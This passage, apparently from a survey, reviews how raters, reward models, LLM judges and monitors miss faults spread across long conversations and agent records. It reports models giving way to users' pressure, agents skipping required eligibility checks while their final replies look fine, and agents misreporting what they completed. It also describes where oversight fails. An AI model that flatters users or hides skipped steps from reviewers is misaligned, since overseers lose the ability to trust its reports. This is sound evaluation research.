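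Malaviya and colleagues stress that context can reverse the ranking of two assistants. Human raters' rankings reversed in two of the three pairs, but only when the assistants had also received the context and written new responses. When only the raters received it, the same assistant stayed ahead in every pair. LLM judges' rankings reversed in all three pairs with the responses unchanged, though one pair had been almost tied.

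The largest study of this kind used an LLM judge instead of people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 15,555 real health conversations with ChatGPT from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their judge scored the replies once with the last few turns, and again with a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations. With the profile, the judge changed its rating from low-risk to high-risk for about one in four of the conversations it had first rated low-risk. Advice to fast, for example, is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. The judge's instructions for the second scoring also asked whether the reply was safe for this particular user, which may have made it stricter. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports a similar gap between evaluators with and without knowledge of the user, and the gap was widest for the most vulnerable users.

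Translation researchers ran into the problem earlier. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) counted a machine as matching human translators if raters' scores for the two showed no statistically significant difference, and one system met that standard. The raters had scored single sentences. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) gave the same translations to professional translators, sometimes as isolated sentences and sometimes as whole articles. Leaving ties aside, the translators thought the human version better expressed the Chinese original in 86 of 189 cases when they saw sentences, but in 104 of 178 when they saw whole articles. In one article, the machine had given the same app three different names, "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", each of which might seem acceptable in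 an isolated sentence. Agreement among the translators was low, with a kappa of 0.13 to 0.32, but they still found a difference that the sentence ratings had not shown.

### Reading half the page

A rater who receives the whole record may not read it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what raters read by blurring the text except where the mouse pointer was. Three hundred crowd workers used this display to choose the more helpful of two assistant responses, the kind of comparison developers use to train reward models.

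Raters rested the pointer on 59% of the words in the prompt and 55% of the words in the responses. Some gaps are expected because readers normally skip short words. But raters skipped more towards the end of a response, particularly the one they went on to reject, so they often seem to have decided partway through. They went back to the prompt in only 26% of cases, even though the texts were short, averaging 356 words for the prompt and both responses together. The mouse display also slowed people down, and they may read differently on an ordinary page.

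Pairs of raters who agreed had read about as much as pairs who disagreed (58% of the words versus 57%), so agreement doesn't show whether raters read to the end. Ratings from people who skip endings also do little to train an assistant to get endings right.

### Approving one command at a time

The paid testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code had much less to read, because each request showed a single command, but only 13.6% of them refused the planted command. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic's automated check, which replaces these requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

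Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. The planted command is a better test of attention, since everyone should have refused it.

When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a command, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible because plans arrive less often than permission requests and are easier to have an opinion about. But a user may reject a sound plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans users catch.

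Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop in refusals from 17% to 5% compares testers who saw it early in a session with testers who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing was random. If it wasn't, testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been overrepresented among those who had already seen fifty requests, in which case fatigue would explain less of the drop than it seems to.

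Developers whose own files were at risk might well refuse more often than these testers did. But the danger was clear from the planted commands themselves. A command that is dangerous only because of something the user wrote earlier should be harder to catch, since the reviewer has to remember that message or go back and find it. The study didn't test this or ask anyone to read a long transcript.

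### Checking the wrong thing

People also miss faults for reasons other than clicking without reading. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a defect. Participants had the full requirements, all of the code, and a warning in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%.

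In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more to check the code than run the required tests, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk that followed from the requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and misread the evidence on the screen in the other five.

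One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this error. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but they would have to think of refunds first. Similarly, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found that LLM judges did much better once someone had told them what to look for.

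Participants had little sense of when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a defect unfixed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results halfway through the session seemed to help. The share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for part of the gain. In the second half, more of their checks were aimed at something the task required, although they checked no more often than before.

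A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had failed the tests. When a faultless task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the drop is consistent with the decline among Anthropic's testers, who had also seen a long run of harmless commands.

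### Long transcripts

Researchers seldom test how people read long records, partly to spare their raters. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) limited conversations to between three and five turns to avoid overloading raters, and de Langis and colleagues excluded the longest tenth of their texts. Professionals also read selectively. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide for people who study agents' records, calls reading everything impractical for large data sets and recommends reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. Reading only the start and end would catch the peanut recipe, since the allergy is in turn 2 and the recipe in turn 14, but not an agent that skipped an eligibility check halfway through a refund.

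*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. In each of its three studies, twelve employees of a large technology company reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent's record lists every step with explanations and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Another participant, while ordering a pizza, read in the record that the basket held three items and believed it, although the browser showed two. Participants also found the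 record repetitive and hard to return to after a break.

The second study tested shorter displays, with the full record still available beside them. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

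The third study compared the ordinary record with an improved display that linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each version. They found the errors faster with the new display, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the answer was right (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The display repeated the agent's mistakes about what it had completed, so the green check marks beside the requirements may have reassured them.

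People can judge long records much more consistently under better conditions. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten graduate students in AI judged agents' runs using the full list of actions, the screenshots and pass-or-fail criteria for each task, and had to cite the steps that supported each verdict. On a sample of runs that two students judged independently, they agreed in 89% to 99% of cases, depending on the agent, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.88. Both students used the same criteria, so both could still have missed faults the criteria didn't mention. The students differed from Magentic-UI's reviewers in expertise, instructions and probably time, and the two studies can't show which of these mattered most.

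## Do reward models use the conversation that precedes a response?

Human raters often skip text they are given. A reward model processes every token it receives, but its score does not necessarily depend on all of them. One way to test whether the model uses the conversation is to change the conversation, keep the response the same, and see whether the score changes.

### Taking away the question

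Xu, Dong and colleagues at the software company Salesforce tested this with mathematics problems in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025). They had language models write 32 solutions to each problem, then scored the solutions with reward models that estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Next they altered the input and scored the solutions again. In some tests they removed the question, and in others they kept it but removed the first half of the solution's steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer. They also swapped questions between solutions and replaced the numbers in a question with random ones.

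Removing the question generally changed the scores least, while removing all the steps changed them much more. Among the changes to the question, random numbers had the largest effect, especially on simple word problems.

The researchers then tested whether including the question helps a reward model pick a correct solution. A 7-billion-parameter solver wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model chose one. Averaged over four sets of problems, the chosen solution was correct 66.5% of the time when the reward model was given the question and 66.1% when it wasn't.

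This result is only weak evidence that the question doesn't matter, because the reward model added little accuracy even when it saw the question. The solver scored 64.4% with no selection. Having the reward model choose among 16 solutions raised that by 2.1 points with the question and 1.7 points without it. Differences this small are also noisy. On one of the four sets, the reward model did better without the question, by three problems out of 500.

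The table gives the average accuracy for all four reward models tested. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions, and the Llama models chose among eight from a much weaker solver. An outcome model learns from whether whole solutions are correct, and a process model learns from labels on individual steps.

| Reward model | No selection | With the question | Without it | With another problem's question |
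|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama process model, 8B | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

The Llama rows are more informative because selection gained 8 to 10 points there. About a quarter of that gain disappeared without the question. A weak solver probably misreads more problems, and a judge can only catch a misreading by checking the question. But the solver and the reward model both differ from those in the Skywork rows, so this explanation is a guess.

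### Why a wrong question does more damage than none

Suppose a question is about a shop that has 12 jars and sells 5, and the solution is "12 − 5 = 7, so 7 jars are left". Anyone who sees only the solution can reconstruct most of the question. If the shop had started with 40 jars and sold 9, the same solution would be wrong, and a good reward model should give it a lower score.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether the text is coherent and don't really understand the problem. That may be right, but altering only the numbers in the question changed the scores, so the models must take the question into account. A more modest conclusion is that these reward models use the question when they have it, but can often score a solution without it because the solution repeats the relevant parts.

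Swapping the questions made selection much worse for a similar reason. Every candidate is then a wrong answer to the question shown, so the reward model has little basis for preferring one to another. The Llama models did slightly worse than no selection. The researchers didn't run the selection test with altered numbers.

A chat response often doesn't repeat the facts it depends on. Nothing in the peanut sauce recipe points to an allergy. If the assistant had opened with "since you can't eat nuts", the reply would have revealed the allergy, but the assistant would probably not have recommended peanuts. Replies that overlook a fact are the least likely to mention it, so the mathematics result probably understates how much a reward model needs the conversation in a case like this.

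### When the prompt decides which response is best

A better test for chat uses responses that are all good, where which one fits depends on the prompt (the text that the assistant is answering). Zhou and Li (2026) built 1,097 such cases in *RMGAP*. For each case, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four prompts that each suited one of the responses. In a case about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt is a request for a precise legal definition, and another is a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

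A reward model that ignored the prompt would give each response the same score under all four prompts. It would therefore rank the same response first every time and be right for one prompt in four. In comparisons of two responses, it would be right for one prompt and wrong for the other, so its accuracy would be 50%.

The best of 24 reward models got 70.0% of the pairs right, and the best score for choosing among four was 49.3%. So the best models do use the prompt, but their scores are less than halfway between what they would get by ignoring it and perfect accuracy. On the chat cases alone, the leading model scored 73.1% on pairs and 56.1% when choosing among four. Two models trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains an assistant on preferences without a separate reward model, scored about 55% on pairs when used as judges.

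Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning. The model with the best pair accuracy ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings only 58% of the time. A model that ignored the prompt would have scored 100%, so this is further evidence that the prompt affects the score, though partly through differences in wording that shouldn't matter.

Language models wrote the test's prompts and responses. Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the cases by hand but give no score for human judges, so it is unclear how close to 100% a careful reader would get. The prompts also state the preferred style openly in a single message, and it may well be harder to notice an allergy mentioned twelve turns earlier.

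### Why training allows a model to ignore the prompt

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a reward model can learn to neglect the prompt. A preference data set usually contains each pair of responses only once, with one prompt, so the model can fit the data by learning which response looks better regardless of the prompt. When the researchers gave a popular 8-billion-parameter reward model its own training pairs with random prompts from the same data, the gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centred on their original values.

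To measure this, they split a reward into a part that depends on the prompt x and a part that depends only on the response y:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{related}}(x,y) + r_{\text{free}}(y)$$

For two responses, let Δr(x) be the gap between their scores under prompt x. The prompt-free gap, Δr_free, is the number that, once subtracted, leaves the model with no preference on average over the prompts that could have produced those responses:

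$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_{\text{free}})\big] = \tfrac12$$

Suppose a reward model scores peanut sauce 3 points above tomato sauce for one user and 1 point below it for another, and the two users are equally likely. The prompt-free gap is then 1, and the prompt-related gaps are +2 and −2. If the model scored peanut sauce 3 points higher for both users, the whole gap would be prompt-free. The split assumes that the two parts add up, an assumption that Mao and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for every reward model.

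They also built training data on which a model would do badly if it ignored the prompt. They took ordinary comparisons and added copies whose prompts ended with an order to make the response as long, or as short, as possible. In each copy, the order reversed the original preference. A model that used the order could learn both versions without conflict. A small reward model with ordinary training mostly learned the rule about length instead. It averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better of two responses, compared with 52.0% for a model trained without the copies.

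Their remedy is to train first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap, then on the rest. This brought the average back to 51.6%. On ordinary preference data, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench average from 72% to 82%. RewardBench doesn't specifically test the use of earlier turns, so the gain doesn't show that the model would take into account an allergy mentioned earlier in the conversation.

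Other methods reward a response when the prompt can be inferred from it. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, and use its error to adjust the reward model's training. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder alone was no better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, so it measures relevance rather than quality. It also tends to treat refusals of harmful requests as off topic, so Lu and colleagues switch the adjustment off when the preferred response looks much less relevant than the rejected one. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes a more direct version, in which a language model guesses the instruction from the response and the reward is the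 overlap between the guess and the real instruction.

These methods should discourage fluent replies to the wrong question, but they could easily miss the problem with the peanut sauce recipe, because a decoder could correctly infer from it that the user wanted a quick topping for noodles.

### Cutting the response instead

Removing part of the response tests something different from removing the conversation before it. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts intact and trained reward models on only the beginning of each response. On one widely used data set, RewardBench accuracy was 75.9% with either whole responses or the first half, 76.4% with the first 40%, and about 70% with the first third. On a data set of human-written responses, training on the first 50% or 40% gave similar results.

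Overall accuracy on that first data set held steady because gains in reasoning offset losses in ordinary chat. Chat accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.2% with half of each response and to 70.4% with two fifths. The other data sets showed much smaller chat losses or none, so the size of this loss may be specific to the first data set.

Qi and colleagues take their results as evidence that the difference between a good and a bad response usually shows early. The labels may also partly explain the results. If raters skim the ends of responses, as de Langis and colleagues found, a reward model can learn little about endings from their preferences.

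The Salesforce result doesn't contradict this, because the two experiments shortened different things. Qi and colleagues shortened the training examples, while the Salesforce researchers shortened the solutions that a finished reward model had to score. Removing the last half of a mathematical solution, which contains the answer, eliminated nearly all of the Skywork models' gain from selection. Neither result shows that a judge can do without the earlier conversation.

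### Which end of a long conversation to cut

When a conversation is too long for the training software, the direction of truncation decides whether the reward model loses the context or the response. Suppose the cooking conversation has these lengths:

| Part | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Turn 1, the greeting | 30 |
| Turn 2, the request for dinners and the allergy | 70 |
| Turns 3 to 11 | 1,900 |
| Turns 12 and 13, the request for a quick noodle sauce | 50 |
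| Turn 14, the peanut sauce recipe | 350 |

The total is 2,400 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, the software has to remove 352.

Truncation from the left removes turns 1 and 2 and the first 252 tokens of what follows, so the reward model gets the whole recipe but not the mention of the allergy. Truncation from the right removes the entire recipe and the last two tokens of turn 13. If the training pair compares this recipe with one for tomato sauce, the two inputs are identical, so they get equal scores and the model learns nothing from the pair.

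Truncation from the left can also leave the reward model with less of the conversation for one candidate than for another, if the software shortens the input for each candidate separately. A 50-token reply that suggests tomato sauce brings the total to 2,100, so the software removes only 52 tokens, which are the greeting and the first 22 tokens of turn 2. If the user mentioned the allergy at the end of that message, it stays in the input for the tomato sauce reply but is cut from the input for the peanut sauce reply, because that reply is longer.

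For *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (2023), Cheng, Xie and colleagues trained reward models with a 512-token limit, cutting longer examples from the left to keep responses complete. They also compared cutting from the left and from the right using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. When they added filler tokens to the right of short examples, cutting from the left gave better accuracy on all four test sets. They suggest that this arrangement is closer to how LLaMA was trained, but a simpler explanation is that cutting from the right removes part of the response. Their comparison shows that the end matters more than the beginning for typical preference pairs. It doesn't measure how much accuracy falls when the cut removes an early message that decides the verdict.

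Practice varies. By default, EasyDeL keeps the end, so it would keep the recipe and drop the mention of the allergy. Li and colleagues' rule for MUSIC would discard the whole conversation.

### Training pairs that differ before the last turn

A reward model may learn little from earlier turns even if it sees the whole conversation, because most multi-turn preference pairs differ only in the final reply. If the assistant made a mistake in turn 5, both conversations in the pair contain it, so training on that pair doesn't teach the model to penalise it. Even when the better reply depends on an earlier turn, the model may be able to predict which reply is preferred from its style.

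Li and colleagues designed MUSIC to supply pairs that differ over several turns. They take the opening of a conversation from an existing data set and have Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, playing both user and assistant for up to five more turns. In the good version, the assistant answers each message normally. In the bad version, it invents an instruction that resembles the user's message but means something different, then answers that instruction well. In the finished record, this answer follows the user's original message.

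A user who asks for a quick noodle sauce might therefore get an excellent recipe for a slow one. Because the bad replies are meant to be good answers to a different request, the reward model can't rely so easily on polish and has to compare each reply with what the user asked. This addresses both the shortcut that Mao and colleagues describe and the lack of differences in earlier turns.

Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the mixture. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 87.2%, compared with 85.7% for a model trained on the ordinary pairs alone. Most of the gain was in reasoning (78.6% to 82.5%), and chat accuracy was practically unchanged.

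In a multi-turn test, each reward model chose the assistant's reply from two, four or eight candidates at every turn of three-turn conversations that started from 1,000 prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the conversations, and those guided by the MUSIC model won more often than those guided by the ordinary one. The advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. Gemini 1.5 Pro had also written the extra training pairs, so some of the advantage may reflect its preferences. Li and colleagues didn't check the result with human raters.

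Three turns are also too few to test whether a reward model uses something from much earlier. The bad replies in MUSIC fail to answer the user's latest message, whereas the peanut sauce does answer it. To train a reward model to take the allergy into account, a data set would need the same noodle request and the same two sauces twice, once after a mention of the allergy and once without it, with opposite preferences. Mao and colleagues' copies with reversed preferences come close to this, but their added instruction is at the end of the prompt, where a model can find it most easily.

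## Which faults appear only across several turns or several conversations?

A judge can catch the peanut sauce mistake by comparing one reply with one earlier message. Some faults require the judge to see more of the conversation, because they consist of a change in what the assistant says or of small signs that mean little on their own.

### Four faults that no single message contains

Suppose the assistant in the cooking conversation says in turn 5 that cooked rice keeps for one day in the fridge, and in turn 11 that it keeps for four. Either reply may look reasonable alone, but they can't both be right. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM judges on a subtler version, in which a later reply contradicts an earlier, correct claim by changing a qualifier. The judge compares two conversations, one with a single planted fault. It gets credit only if it picks the better conversation,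 the faulty turn and the type of fault, since it could pick the right conversation for the wrong reason.

An assistant can also drop a standing instruction. If a user asks at the start for every answer in exactly three bullet points, a reply of five good paragraphs in turn 12 is a mistake. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven models on such instructions. Depending on the model, 62.4% to 100% of replies satisfied both the instruction and the latest request. The average barely changed between turn 3 (90.9%) and turn 12 (90.0%), so distance from the instruction wasn't the main problem over this range. Zhu and Yuan also asked the models to restate the instruction at the same point in each conversation. The models could restate it in 88.6% of the failures, so asking an assistant whether it remembers an instruction is a poor test of whether it is following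 it.

Giving way to a user's pressure can take much longer. In Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, an LLM plays a user who is confidently wrong and keeps arguing for up to 25 exchanges. One such user insists that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answers that the sensors detect metal, but gives in at the 12th exchange. Across 100 questions with a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the falsehood in 25% of cases after five exchanges and 65% after 25. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 51% and 97%. (They include a few cases, 2% and 6%, in which the model didn't give the correct answer to begin with.)

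But an assistant is sometimes right to change its position. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who believes a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant says that the delay alone doesn't prove intent. If the user just insists, the assistant should hold its position, but if the user produces a message in which the colleague admits it was deliberate, the assistant should change its mind. If the assistant changes its mind in both cases, its first and last replies could be the same, so the judge needs the messages in between.

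Their judge therefore reads whole conversations of ten messages. Eight recent models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the assistant's first reply, compared with the 80% expected from an even spread over its five replies. Longer pressure doesn't always produce more sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images as well as text, and two were less sycophantic in their reasoning over several turns than in a single turn. Grok 4.2's rate fell from 37% to 11%.

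Signs of distress can also build up gradually. A user mentions sleeping badly, later says they have stopped answering friends, and later still asks for help finding a new home for their dog. An assistant could give kind, practical answers to all three messages and miss the pattern. Its replies can also add to the harm. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with conditions such as depression, psychosis or mania. An LLM judge found the chatbots' behaviour more concerning as the conversations went on, often because replies that would support most people reinforced the simulated user's problem. The simulated users had instructions to provoke unsafe replies, so the behaviour probably worsened more sharply than it would in ordinary use.

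### Three ways to score a conversation

A judge can score each message alone, score the last reply using the conversation history, or score the conversation as a whole. The table shows what a careful judge could detect with each method.

| Fault | Each message alone | Last reply with its history | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly dangerous advice in turn 5 of 14 | Yes | In view, but not what the judge is scoring | Yes |
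| Turn 11 of 14 contradicts turn 5 | No | In view, but not what the judge is scoring | Yes |
| Last reply drops a standing instruction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant gives way a little at a time | Only if the judge knows the right answer and someone compares the scores | Yes, if the last reply gives way | Yes |
| Distress spread over many messages | Faintly | Yes, if the last reply should have responded to it | Yes |
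| Signs split between two conversations | No | No | No |

Judging the whole conversation works better in nearly every row of the table, but there are good reasons to score single messages. Doing so costs less, shows where the problem is, and makes it possible to block a bad reply before the user reads it. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) withheld the history from its judge so that earlier replies wouldn't influence the score for the current one. The judge instead received a description of the user's situation, which probably contained much of the necessary context.

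The judge in SPINE also saw only the current exchange, along with the false claim and the correct answer. It scored how firmly each reply held to the correct answer, and the researchers tracked that score through the conversation. The judge agreed with a human annotator in 88 of 100 cases on whether a reply had given in completely. Judging one exchange at a time works here because SPINE's users are always wrong, so any retreat is a fault. It wouldn't work for the missed deadline, where a retreat may be justified.

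Weilnhammer and colleagues scored both the individual exchanges and the whole conversations. A conversation's average exchange score had a correlation of 0.87 with its score as a whole, so scoring exchanges may often be enough for comparing chatbots. But a correlation over 810 conversations mostly reflects the difference between generally safe and generally unsafe ones. We can learn little from it about the conversations that matter here, in which every reply looks fine.

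Scoring the last reply with its history catches any fault that shows up in that reply. To catch faults in earlier replies, a judge could score every reply this way, but it would have to reread the earlier exchanges each time. For a conversation of ten exchanges, it would read 55 exchanges (1 + 2 + ... + 10) instead of 10.

A judge who sees the whole conversation can unfairly blame an early response for ignoring something the user said later. If the user first mentions the nut allergy in turn 12, suggesting a peanut dish in turn 5 was not a mistake. A single score also doesn't show when the conversation went wrong, which people find hard to pinpoint. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), an automated system and clinical annotators agreed almost perfectly on which conversations contained risk. But when at least two annotators saw risk in a conversation, they placed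 its start at the same turn only 61.3% of the time. LLM judges may also be worse at judging whole conversations than single turns. In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that AI raters agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns of conversations with images, and markedly less on whole conversations.

### Ten messages at 0.3

Suppose a monitor estimates the probability that each message reflects a real risk, and alerts someone if any estimate reaches 0.8. A user sends ten messages, and each gets 0.3. The monitor never raises an alert. Yet if the ten messages were independent, the probability that at least one reflects a real risk would be

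$$1-(1-0.3)^{10} = 1-0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this kind of failure formally. Let g be a score for one turn alone, with threshold τ, and G a score that also uses the earlier turns, with threshold θ. The failure occurs when a conversation breaks a safety policy and

$$\max_i g(t_i) < \tau \quad \text{but} \quad \max_i G(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}) \ge \theta$$

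The 97% is usually wrong, though, because messages from one person about one situation are not independent. Suppose all ten are versions of "I can't take much more of this", and the only uncertainty is whether the user means their thesis or their life. Then either all ten reflect a real risk or none do, so the probability that at least one does is still 30%. Or suppose half of the users who write this way are in crisis, and each of their messages has an independent 0.6 probability of reflecting a real risk, while the other users' messages never do. Each message still gets 0.3, but the probability that at least one reflects a real risk is about 50%.

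The ten scores are the same in all three cases, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish 30% from 97%. A judge that reads the messages together might notice that the third one mentions a supervisor and a deadline.

An assistant's replies also depend on its earlier ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations that had turned concerning, replaced the first clearly concerning reply with a safer one, and continued from there. The chatbot's next replies were safer than in the original conversations, and the difference was still detectable five exchanges later.

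A monitor that treats messages as independent would also flag almost every long conversation. Fifty harmless messages with a risk of 5% each would have a combined risk of 92%. Such a monitor mostly measures length, but a badly built test can still give it a high score. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a public data set, every gradual attack had three user messages and every direct attack in the comparison group had one, so a program that only counted messages would separate the two groups perfectly.

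### What single-turn tests hide

In Anthropic's published tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed clear risk, and the later Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. In scenarios with several turns, the figures were 56% and 86%. The two tests use different scenarios and criteria, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of conversation length. But on the single-message test alone, the two models would have seemed almost equally safe.

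*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by comparing a model with itself. The model answers the same question twice, once when it is asked alone and once when it is the last message of a conversation on related topics, and GPT-4.1 picks the better answer. If the conversation made no difference, each answer would win half the time. For nine of the ten models, the answer given in conversation won less than half the time, including GPT-5 Chat (40.2%) and GPT-5.2 (47.6%). The exception was Qwen 3 8B, at 53.2%.

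The final question in TurnWise makes sense without the earlier messages, and a model other than the one being tested wrote the earlier replies. The test therefore measures how much a conversation degrades an answer that doesn't depend on it, but it can't detect whether a model contradicts itself or forgets what the user said.

When the answer does depend on earlier messages, the loss is larger. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one example, the user asks how long Jay will take to prepare for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. An assistant that answers before the message about melting will say three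 hours, and Laban and Hayashi found that models rely too heavily on their own earlier attempts.

Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given complete. When the models got all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their performance, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop. A model's best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, so one sampled conversation is a poor guide to how an assistant usually performs. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop has since shrunk to 33%.

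Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, rather than to a lack of ability. Whatever the cause, a judge that sees only the message about melting and the reply "three hours" can't tell that the reply is wrong.

Judges can still choose the worse reply when they have the conversation history. *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on choosing between two final replies in conversations with at least four user messages. In roughly 70% of cases, a user's next message did something different from the one before, such as giving feedback after asking a question. With plain instructions, GPT-4o picked the reply marked as better in 56% to 76% of cases, depending on the data set.

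Asking GPT-4o to label the function of each message before choosing between two replies raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on three data sets and lowered it by 2 on the fourth. Combining this with a prompt to compare the replies on principles such as truth and relevance raised accuracy on all four, by 2 to 7 points. The best reward model scored 67% to 84%, but it was scored more leniently than GPT-4o. GPT-4o had to pick the right reply in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% for a reward model.

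Conversation length seemed to matter little. In conversations with at least seven user messages, the best reward model did about as well as before, and GPT-4o did better on one data set and worse on another. But the two candidate responses in each Amulet case share the same history, so the test doesn't show whether a judge would notice that turn 11 contradicted turn 5.

### Signs in separate conversations

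On Monday, a user writes a furious message about a former manager, and on Thursday, in a new conversation, asks when the car park at that office usually empties. Each message is common on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this pattern, in which a later request looks harmless without the earlier conversation.

The judge needs information from Monday, because a visitor looking for a parking space could have written the same words as Thursday's conversation. OpenAI now carries short safety notes from one conversation to the next in rare, high-risk cases. In its own tests of risk spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 25% to 38% or from 50% to 76%.

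Linking conversations can also cast suspicion on harmless users, since most people who are angry on Monday and ask about parking on Thursday just need somewhere to park. If the user asks the second question from another account, or asks another company's assistant, there may be no record that contains both messages.

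## What is missed when an agent is judged by its final reply?

In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, an agent can skip the required eligibility check, refund the right amount, and send the same reply as an agent that did the check. A judge that reads only the reply can't detect the skipped check, but the judge can still get a respectable score.

### Three hundred planted faults

The agent at the desk has seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, and then either refund the authorised amount or escalate the case. It replies last and may claim only what the record supports. As in a real payment system, the refund tool pays even if the agent has not confirmed eligibility.

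A script that always follows the procedure produced 100 faultless runs. Mohammadi's software then made 50 faulty runs for each of six kinds of fault, each by changing one step of a faultless run and replaying it. Four of these kinds of fault don't change a word of the final reply.

The main judge was Qwen 2.5 14B, a small model from 2024 that runs on one workstation. In one test it saw only the request and the final reply. It flagged faulty runs with unchanged replies just as often as the faultless originals of those runs, so its flags weren't evidence that it had detected the faults. It flagged about half of these faulty runs, ranging from 34% to 76% depending on the kind of fault.

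Recall counts only the faulty runs that a judge flags. Mohammadi's alternative, paired discrimination, also subtracts the flags on the originals:

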